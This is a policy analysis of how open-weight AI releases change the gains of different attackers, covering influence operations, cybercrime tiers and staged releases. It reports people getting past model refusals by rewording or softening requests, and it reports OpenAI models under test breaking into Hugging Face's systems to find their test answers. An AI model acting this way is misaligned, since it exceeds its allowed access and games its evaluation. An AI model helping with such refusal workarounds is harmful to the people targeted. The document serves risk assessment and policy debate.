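| Seven fake journalists (Iran) | ChatGPT | ChatGPT accounts | Nearly 100 articles, few reactions to comments | Antoniuk |
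| Rybar (Russia) | ChatGPT | ChatGPT accounts | Top of Category 3 | OpenAI |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Russia, in the Central African Republic) | Claude | A tip from outside researchers | Category 4 | Anthropic |
| Fake newsrooms run by LKM Company (France) | Claude | Anthropic's own investigation | Category 2 | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Claude | Anthropic's own investigation | Category 3 | Anthropic |
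| Political tweets in Kenya | Claude | A tip from OpenAI | Category 1 | Anthropic |

Most cases in the table involve closed models, partly because the providers of those models can search their own logs. The ratings can't show whether operations that use open models reach fewer people, because none of the four cases involving open models has a rating.

Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI first placed a campaign with AI newsreaders at Category 3, mostly because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

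### Audience or volume

The clearest evidence that distribution matters more than text comes from Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of its operators had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

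OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably caused the difference in views. Follower counts explain much of it, but the larger account also got about three and a half times as many views per follower, so the topic or X's recommendations may have contributed. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but the same model wrote all of them from the same prompt, so better AI can't explain the difference.

Larger cases show the same pattern. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. It also used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles, but most of the articles drew little visible reaction. (Anthropic stopped the operation early, so it might have found readers if it had continued.) Radio Lengo Songo reached Category 4 because it already had an FM frequency and partners in Russian state media. CopyCop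 used a much weaker model than LKM, but it had influencers to spread its stories.

CopyCop's operators prepare particular fakes, such as a forged letter or a deepfake of a supposed whistleblower, and influencers then promote them. The thousands of AI articles help indirectly, mostly by making the websites look like real news outlets. CopyCop doesn't seem to rely on publishing so many articles that a few catch the eye of somebody famous. A campaign that did would benefit directly from volume, because it would need only a few hits. If one article in 10,000 succeeded, 19,000 articles a month would produce about two hits a month, while 1,900 would produce about one every five months.

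Reply bots don't need followers because they post under other people's tweets. Darren Linvill, who studied the network that switched to Dolphin, said a more recent group of pro-Trump bots were "there to just be occasionally seen in those replies", Futurism reports. Low engagement is therefore a poor measure of failure, but the accounts have to survive long enough for somebody to see them. When X announced that it had found Chinese bots stirring up opposition to American data centers, Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts and found no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

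Targeting is a better argument than volume that AI helps influence operations. The MEK operation collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, politics and arrest history. It also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of them. Few organizations previously had the resources to study so many people this closely. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, but that scale measures how far a message spreads, so a private conversation that persuades or endangers one person barely affects the rating.

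It is still unclear whether any of this changes opinions (DiResta, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, 2026). Shortly before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) found limited evidence that several Russian operations had meaningfully affected how people would vote. The evidence suggests that distribution matters more than volume for public posts, but there is too little evidence to say whether this also holds for private, targeted persuasion.

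### Who gains from open weights

The next open release won't help anyone much with writing posts and articles. Llama 3 has been public since April 2024 and is good enough for CopyCop. Text is also a small part of a campaign's cost. One Rybar proposal for a campaign in Africa had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, while 19,000 rewrites a month with a commercial model would cost about $6,800 a year at the price used above.

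Closed models' refusals seldom stop these operations either. When Claude declined to name real people as militants for the Russian operator in the Central African Republic, the operator switched to anonymous sources. When it identified a dossier on a Malaysian politician as defamatory, the operator negotiated milder wording. An uncensored open model saves such operators some of the effort of working around refusals.

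The main benefit of open models is secrecy, and commercial firms have good reason to want it because they sell their clients deniability. Anthropic traced LKM's 70 websites to a single Claude account. If LKM had run its own model, Anthropic would have had no account to find, although the sites' shared hosting would still have linked them to each other. Russian and Chinese state operators want the same protection but already get it from older open models.

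An attacker who wants an agent to hold hundreds of private conversations could gain more from a new open-weight model, because this work needs a strong model and would leave an incriminating record with any company that hosted the model. A state service that hunts dissidents abroad is one such attacker, and it can pay for the servers. The Chinese authorities could probably get a private copy of a domestic model anyway, so they would gain less than a government without its own AI industry.

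Small domestic operators gain mostly convenience from open models. The man behind the Bangladeshi campaign rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, which one home computer could easily handle. With an open model he wouldn't need the accounts, but he wouldn't get more viewers. He writes in Bengali for villagers, so a small model fluent in Bengali would probably help him more than a frontier model he can't run.

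## Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

The man behind the Bangladeshi campaign would gain little from the next open model. But thousands of people might each gain a little, and together they could do more harm than a few skilled groups that each gain a lot. To compare them, we have to multiply an attacker's gain by the number of similar attackers, how likely each is to attack and how much damage a successful attack does. For each tier, over one year:

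*added harm = number of actors × chance that each attempts an attack × added chance of success × harm per success*

The total harm from a release is the sum of the harm from each tier. The added chance of success is how much more likely an actor is to succeed with the released model than with its next-best access. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Petty offenders | Capable groups |
|---|---|---|
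| Number of actors | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each attempts an attack | 10% | 10% |
| Added chance of success | 5 points | 2 points |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 50 | 0.02 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $1 billion |
| Added harm a year | $1 million | $20 million |

The ten groups add 20 times as much harm as the 10,000 offenders. If a group's attack caused $50 million in harm instead of $1 billion, the two totals would be equal.

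The groups' average of $20 million a year comes from about one extra successful attack every 50 years, at a cost of $1 billion. Ten years of crime statistics would probably show 500 extra petty crimes and no extra attack by a group, even though the groups are the bigger problem.

### Which input matters most

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles a tier's total, so the most uncertain input affects the result most. For the capable groups, that input is the harm per success. The ranges below are also invented, and each row changes one input.

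| Input for the capable groups | Low | High | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3 | 30 | $6 million to $60 million |
| Chance that each attempts an attack | 1% | 50% | $2 million to $100 million |
| Added chance of success | 0.2 points | 10 points | $2 million to $100 million |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 billion | $200,000 to $200 million |

The groups fall below the offenders' $1 million only under the lowest estimate of harm. Few attacks on this scale have happened, so there is little data on what the next one would cost. There is much more data on petty crime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about $19,300 per complaint, though people who lost very little may not have complained.

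The groups' total also depends on their alternatives to the released model. A skilled group that can get around a closed model's safeguards might gain only 0.05 percentage points from the release instead of two. The ten groups would then add $500,000 a year, half as much as the offenders.

A release can also attract new attackers, prompt more attempts or make each attack more damaging. To allow for this, Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm each tier causes with AI and subtract the harm it would cause without AI. Suppose the offenders' success rate and the share of them who try both rise from 10% to 15%. The harm they cause would rise from $2 million to $4.5 million a year, an increase of $2.5 million, compared with $1 million if only the success rate had changed.

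### Everyday cybercrime

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Individuals and businesses each lose about $200 billion, and defenses cost $100 billion. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the damage comes from many small incidents, so a slight general increase is expensive. A 2% rise would cost $10 billion a year, but the data are too poor for anyone to detect it directly.

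Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among five tiers of attacker, adapted from RAND's. They then estimated how much harm would result if an API gave anyone access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm per success | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $10,000 to $20,000 | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
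| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $250,000 to $550,000 | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $4 million | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 | Attacks on hardened targets or software suppliers | $50 million to $500 million | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $3 billion to $10 billion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

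The two lowest tiers account for 73% of the added harm, but this doesn't settle whether weak attackers are the greater worry, because the team chose its inputs to add up to $500 billion and calls the dominance of the lower tiers a modeling choice. The top two tiers add little because the team assumes that AI leads to only 2% to 5% more attempts, and that at least 99% of the extra attempts fail because unskilled newcomers make them. If attacks in these tiers instead rose by 20%, as the team assumes for one kind of phishing, and succeeded at the usual rates, they would add $18 billion, as much as the third tier.

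For open weights, the team doubles every tier's added harm, to a total of $135.8 billion, but cites no evidence for the doubling. By using the same factor for amateurs and intelligence agencies, the team assumes that both gain in the same proportion, so its model can't show who gains most from a release.

Some of the lower tiers' figures also look high. The team puts ransomware against small and medium-sized companies at $55 billion a year without AI. Murray and colleagues report that all ransomware victims together paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. Victims also lose business and have to rebuild their systems, but the gap is still very large. In their example of professional gangs attacking smaller companies, Murray and colleagues multiply about 2,000 attempts a year by a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in harm, which comes to $102 million a year. The scenarios don't match exactly,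 but a 500-fold difference shows how little anyone knows about the harm from each tier.

The gangs in that example attack so often that one more percentage point of success would add $16 million a year.

### Rare and very large attacks

In 2017 two worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, damaged data around the world. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. The report on cybercrime damages, which Halstead and Righetti co-wrote, cites a high-end figure of $10 billion for WannaCry, so the cost of even a famous attack is uncertain.

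Both attacks could have been worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

The hardest part of making a major computer worm is building what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. They asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build one within three months. The typical respondent thought this would make a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 about three times as likely. Using their own model, Halstead and Righetti estimate the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, assuming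 open weights and no safeguards.

A rise of just 0.2% to 2% in everyday cybercrime could cost as much, on average, as the whole added threat of worms, though a worm does its damage all at once.

The median expert expected AI to provide this much help with exploits in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. They could not rule out that an open model at Mythos's level, without safeguards, would already provide that much help. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests, but those tests don't show how many moderately skilled hackers could use it to build an elite exploit.

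People can easily exaggerate the harm the strongest attackers would do. To be catastrophic, a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, according to a report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as the worst cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

Deaths from terrorism are heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme attacks account for a large share of the total. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) counted 994 attacks over 40 years that killed at least ten people. Their death tolls roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, which gives:

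*chance that such an attack kills at least x people = (x ÷ 10)^−1.4*

By this formula, one attack in 25 kills at least 100 people, one in 630 kills at least 1,000, and one in 2,900 kills at least 3,000, about as many as died on September 11. Among 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that large would be 29%. The paper cites an earlier estimate of 23%. The deadliest tenth of the attacks would cause about half of the deaths.

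Under the same formula, doubling the number of attacks would double the expected number that kill at least 3,000 people, while doubling the death toll of every attack would multiply that number by 2.6. AI that made existing terrorists deadlier would therefore raise the risk of the worst attacks more than AI that increased the number of terrorists by the same proportion.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* found that small and large attacks fit a single distribution, and concluded that large ones need no special explanation. This is a reason not to separate weak and strong attackers too sharply. But the data combine attackers of every kind, so the finding doesn't mean that a lone attacker could have carried out the September 11 attacks.

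### Why the answer depends on the crime

Fraud most resembles the invented petty offenders. Each victim's loss is limited and one failed attempt doesn't prevent the next, so total losses depend mostly on the number of attempts. This favors the view that many weak attackers matter most. But large criminal businesses also run scams, so the volume doesn't always come from amateurs. Hacking includes both everyday crime, where volume matters, and worms, where a single skilled team can cause billions of dollars in damage.

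A biological attack fails if any stage fails. Anterola and colleagues list six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and several depend more on materials or laboratory skill than on information. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of getting the planning right and a 10% chance at each of three physical stages. The overall chance of success is then one in 5,000. A model that raises the planning chance to 80% quadruples the overall chance, but only to one in 1,250. An expert team might have a 90% chance with the planning and 50% at each physical stage, or 11.3% overall. If a model raises one physical stage to 60%, the team's overall chance rises to 13.5%.

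The team's added chance of success equals that of about 38 novices combined. The few capable teams would therefore matter more, unless novices willing to try outnumbered them by more than about 38 to 1. Nobody knows the real ratio, because biological attacks are so rare, and Anterola and colleagues did not estimate the expected harm. They also warn that treating each stage as a single hurdle can understate the risk, because attackers may have more than one way past some stages.

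The formula works worst for propaganda, because nobody has a good measure of the harm from a successful campaign. Propaganda is easy to produce in bulk, and Tse and colleagues add that people can remove any AI labels from an open model's output, which makes large campaigns harder to trace. But the thousandth post on a subject probably has less effect than the first. An operation's reach also depends heavily on its existing audience, so a few operators with large followings probably do more harm than thousands without them.

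### Scarce skill, competent groups and defenses

Some researchers worry most about mass access because they think many people would like to do harm but few have the skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls skilled labor the main limit on the number of cyberattacks and argues that AI is removing that limit. It also cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017, but most of that rise came before AI was very useful for hacking.

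The history of worms is better evidence for this view. Between 1998 and 2005, according to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If AI made it easy again, many people would probably be willing to try.

However, attackers who no longer lack skill may run into other limits. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased risk most for amateur phishing, but the number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for an increase in any of their nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would still hold attackers back. Willingness also varies by crime, with far more people wanting to steal money than to kill strangers.

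The opposing view is that a few competent groups cause most of the severe harm. NotPetya, the September 11 attacks and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack all came from organizations. But these cases don't show that releasing a model's weights would make such organizations much more dangerous. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought the safeguards on closed models would mainly affect less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could probably get around them. If so, competent groups may cause most of the severe harm whether or not a developer publishes its weights, while weaker attackers account for more of the harm that the release adds.

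Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal risk framework, put more weight on defenses than on who has access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often can't detect whether a request is harmful, since a phishing email, for example, can look like ordinary marketing. They conclude that the main protection has to come from outside the model, such as from email filters, and note that defenders can use AI too.

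Defensive AI would probably help more against weak attackers than strong ones. If it canceled half of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, Anterola and colleagues' total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it canceled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain, nearly all from criminals who attack large companies. Defenses work only if people use them. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited about two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

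### When strong attackers equip weak ones

Counting each tier of attackers separately assumes that the tiers don't help each other. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency. The WannaCry worm used them in May and the NotPetya worm in June. The hackers behind both worms were skilled and worked for states, but the leak spared them the hardest part of the work.

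Skills can spread in the same way. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. There were later reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones. The increase began before those reports, so it may have had other causes. But fighters who return from a war can teach skills that a model can't.

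A strong group can change the totals considerably by helping weaker attackers. Suppose one of the ten capable groups builds a tool that lets 1% of the petty offenders cause $10 million in harm each instead of $20,000. With the same chances as before, those 100 people would add $5 million a year, five times as much as all 10,000 offenders did in the original example.

The formula would count that $5 million under petty offenders, even though it depends on the group sharing its tool. If the group could have built the tool with an older model, the release adds none of the $5 million. If the release makes the group 20 percentage points more likely to build and share the tool, it adds $1 million on average.

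Weaker attackers can also use criminal AI services, many of which run on commercial models rather than open weights. The sellers of these services, like people who post uncensored models, want others to use their work. An intelligence agency usually wants to keep its best tools secret, so a less capable group with a reason to share may do more to equip petty offenders.

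## What the distribution of gains means for release decisions

A developer with a finished model can publish the weights immediately, weaken the model before publishing them, delay publication, or sell access and never publish them. Each choice hinders some attackers and makes almost no difference to others. A developer that worries about terrorists may therefore choose differently from one that worries about the Chinese military, even with the same model.

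| What the developer does | Attackers it hinders most | Attackers it hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to refuse, then publishes the weights | Novices who don't look for a modified copy | Everyone else |
| Removes dangerous material from the training data | People who use the model as published | Teams that can train the missing skill back in |
| Delays the weights by a few weeks | Criminals who rely on flaws that defenders can fix quickly | Terrorists, and states that plan for years |
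| Sells monitored access only | Fraud crews that keep losing accounts, and spies who need secrecy | Leading AI states |
| Sells access to vetted customers only | The same attackers, plus those who are good at jailbreaks and false accounts | Leading AI states |

The Chinese military already has strong domestic models, so denying it a new one is usually a weak reason to withhold the weights.

If criminals or sanctioned states gain most, the developer should test what those attackers could do with the model. To simulate a gang, testers could use a ready-made uncensored copy on rented chips for a month. Their comparison group would have an older open model and commercial accounts that close every few days. To simulate a sanctioned state, experienced hackers could get one server, six months and permission to retrain the model.

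As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer tests how much a new model helps a criminal gang and a state. The gang breaks into 12 of 100 test networks with its old tools and 20 with the new model, while the state goes from 40 to 43. A developer that tested only the state, because it looks more dangerous, would report a gain of three networks and miss the gang's gain of eight.

Official tests are not yet this detailed. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 exploit-writing tasks.

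### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI includes a procedure for deciding how to release a model. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is too risky if the first three together outweigh the fourth. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

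- Green: publish the weights. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even if someone makes an uncensored or maliciously retrained copy.
- Yellow: restrict or stage the release. The developer might open access gradually, let approved researchers examine the model, or offer an API while it decides about the weights.
- Red: suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it. Only hosting sites, defenders and governments can still respond.

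Developers are supposed to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could do with it after retraining it. This caution is sensible because such an attacker could pass the retrained copy to weaker ones. But a frightening test result doesn't prove that releasing the model would add much to what attackers can already do.

Tse and colleagues therefore also compare the release with existing models. They recommend outside audits and the most intensive testing if the model exceeds the best closed models, standardized tests if it equals them, and lighter checks if it is well below them.

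This comparison underestimates the gain of attackers who can't keep a closed account, so a release that helps them a lot may still get only the lighter checks. Developers could avoid this by also comparing the release with the best open model that each tier can run.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected late in training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can build attacks from real software flaws. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2%, and the best closed model in the comparison 78%. Attackers who depended on open models therefore had a lot to gain from GLM-5.3.

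Z.AI announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying weights.

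The two-week delay applied only to the weights. Before they came out, customers could use the model through an API or a subscription from $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay therefore hindered only attackers who wanted to remove the safeguards or hide their work, and two weeks would make little difference to an intelligence service on a year-long operation.

The value of such a delay depends mostly on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model could help criminals find 1,000 exploitable flaws. During a two-week delay, security partners find 600, programmers write fixes for 300, and users install 100 of those fixes. Criminals who then download the weights can still use 900 flaws. With a three-month delay, users might install 500 fixes, leaving 500 flaws.

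Fixes that users haven't installed can even help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 has built attacks on Firefox from published fixes. In the example, 200 flaws would have public fixes that nobody had installed, and criminals might find those flaws more easily than before the delay.

Z.AI has published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects, which gave defenders some help. But defenders who watch closed models already have some warning, because, as AISI points out, the lag between closed and open models shows when an ability will become available without a closed developer's protections. That lag is four to seven months, and two more weeks adds only about a tenth to it.

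A longer delay would give people more time to install fixes, provided no other developer published an equally capable model first. Z.AI's staged release didn't make the published model much safer, since Anthropic's researchers could still get past its safeguards with simple techniques. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead chosen to permanently require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

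### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking by removing security-related data from two stages of training, while keeping the general programming tasks. The company says it wants to avoid publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

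*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to build an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. The programs included the Linux kernel, and their usual defenses were switched on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%.

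The reduction is small for an attacker who can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the published model would succeed on 43% of attempts, compared with 54% for the other version. With five attempts per task instead of three, the published model would solve 94% of the tasks. In practice, the cuts may have left it unable to do some tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

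The cuts have different effects on different tiers:

- Novices and ordinary criminals use the model as they find it, or download a copy that no longer refuses. Removing refusals doesn't restore missing knowledge, so these attackers lose the most. They can still try again.
- A skilled gang could give the model technical articles about the flaw it wants to exploit. Tse and colleagues warn that filtering limits what a model knows but doesn't stop it from using information that someone supplies.
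- A sanctioned state's hackers have exploits of their own and could train the model on them. They lose some time and money.
- China's military could ask Moonshot for the version without the cuts.

If a skilled team retrains the model and republishes it, novices get the missing ability back as well.

The reduction matters more once we count the attackers' alternatives. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. On that test, an attacker who could use DeepSeek's model would gain 4.8 points from the version of Kimi without the cuts and nothing from the published one, so a modest cut was enough to remove the whole gain from the release.

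Other results are less reassuring. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who had been using it gained a great deal from K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot also justified the release by noting that the model trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. That eases concern about spies who have access to those closed models, but it is less relevant to a gang that doesn't.

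Filtering training data may work better against biological weapons than against hacking. Hacking skill comes with general programming skill, which developers want to keep, but fewer customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defenses, and cite studies in which filtered models resisted malicious retraining and did no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering would mostly hinder novices, who depend on the model for knowledge that experts already have.

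### Defenders who lack good closed access

Defenders also gain from open weights only to the extent that these are better than the models they could otherwise use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Axios reports that safeguards prevented American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

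The closed models were little use to Hugging Face if they wouldn't do the work, even though they may well have been better. Open weights also let a victim examine stolen passwords and attack records on its own machines, without sending them to another company.

An amateur who used closed models to hack at least 14 companies had much less trouble. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The attacker claimed to have permission and reworded any request that a model refused. These are only two cases, involving different models, but they show how safeguards can block a defender who needs help quickly without stopping an attacker who keeps rewording requests.

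Not every defender gains as much as Hugging Face did. A large bank can register for a closed developer's best security model, so it has less need for an open one. A small hospital may have no such access, but it probably can't run GLM-5.2 either. The defenders who gain most have technical staff but no suitable closed model. Examples include a regional security company, a university, or a government agency that can't send its data abroad. A security company can also use an open model to protect many small customers.

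A developer could weigh the two sides by counting break-ins. Suppose a release lets criminals break into 200 more organizations a year. Suppose also that 5,000 organizations without a good alternative adopt the model, and their yearly chance of a break-in falls from 10% to 7%. They avoid 150 break-ins, so the release causes 50 more than it prevents. It would break even at about 6,700 organizations. (The organizations that adopt the model may not be the ones that criminals attack.)

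If OpenAI and Anthropic approved defenders before an emergency and relaxed the safeguards for them, those defenders would gain less from open weights. Hugging Face's experience therefore supports giving defenders better access to closed models as much as it supports open releases.

### What each policy position assumes about attackers

In 2024 the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That advice depends on officials noticing when attackers begin to gain more. Misuse of self-hosted models is hard to detect, so officials who wait for known attacks could act too late. Regular tests of what open models can do, like those by AISI and CAISI, give earlier warning.

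By July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

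The letter's argument about defenders assumes that attackers will have advanced AI whatever American developers publish. This assumption is true of China and largely true of spies who can maintain false accounts. It is less true of a gang whose best alternative is an old open model, because a new release improves the gang's tools as well as its victims' defenses.

The signatories don't all see the danger the same way. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

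Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter a few days later. He opposed a ban, reasoning that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build models stronger than America's, whether or not anyone published them. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. His second worry was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he accepted that open weights might carry more risk.

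Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that broad access necessarily favors defenders. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense could take years.

This position assumes that the strongest states gain almost nothing from published weights. That assumption fits the evidence about China, but it fits Russia, Iran and North Korea less well because chip controls don't stop these countries from running published models. However, controls that slowed Chinese developers would leave these countries with weaker models to download.

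Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, though Amodei denies wanting protection from competitors, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to a testing agency. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same rules. This objection gives more weight to competition with a strong state than to misuse by weaker attackers. If criminals gain most from a release, a delay of a few weeks may be worthwhile, especially if defenders can use the model in the meantime. Amodei agrees that testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

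Uren thinks the effort to keep dangerous models from attackers is unwinnable and wants governments to concentrate on better security. This view assumes that attackers at every tier will soon have equivalent models whatever any one developer does. For hacking, the short lag between closed and open-weight models supports that assumption, though a delay can still help defenders who use it to install fixes. Better security software would do little against a biological attack.

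American policy is still unsettled. The government restricts chip exports and tests models, and Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The Act uses the computing power used to train a model as a first sign of danger, and this approach treats risk as depending more on the model than on who gains from it. Someone who substantially modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, but a ransomware group that strips out safeguards won't comply.

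China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that open-model developers and communities warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. This can help a business that might misuse a model by accident, but it doesn't stop attackers who ignore the rules. Meta's license, for example, did not stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama.

China also proposed stricter export controls in October. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, because foreigners could use them against critical infrastructure or defense companies. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, they could deprive North Korean hackers and foreign criminals of the best new models available to them, while the Chinese military could still get the models directly from the developers.
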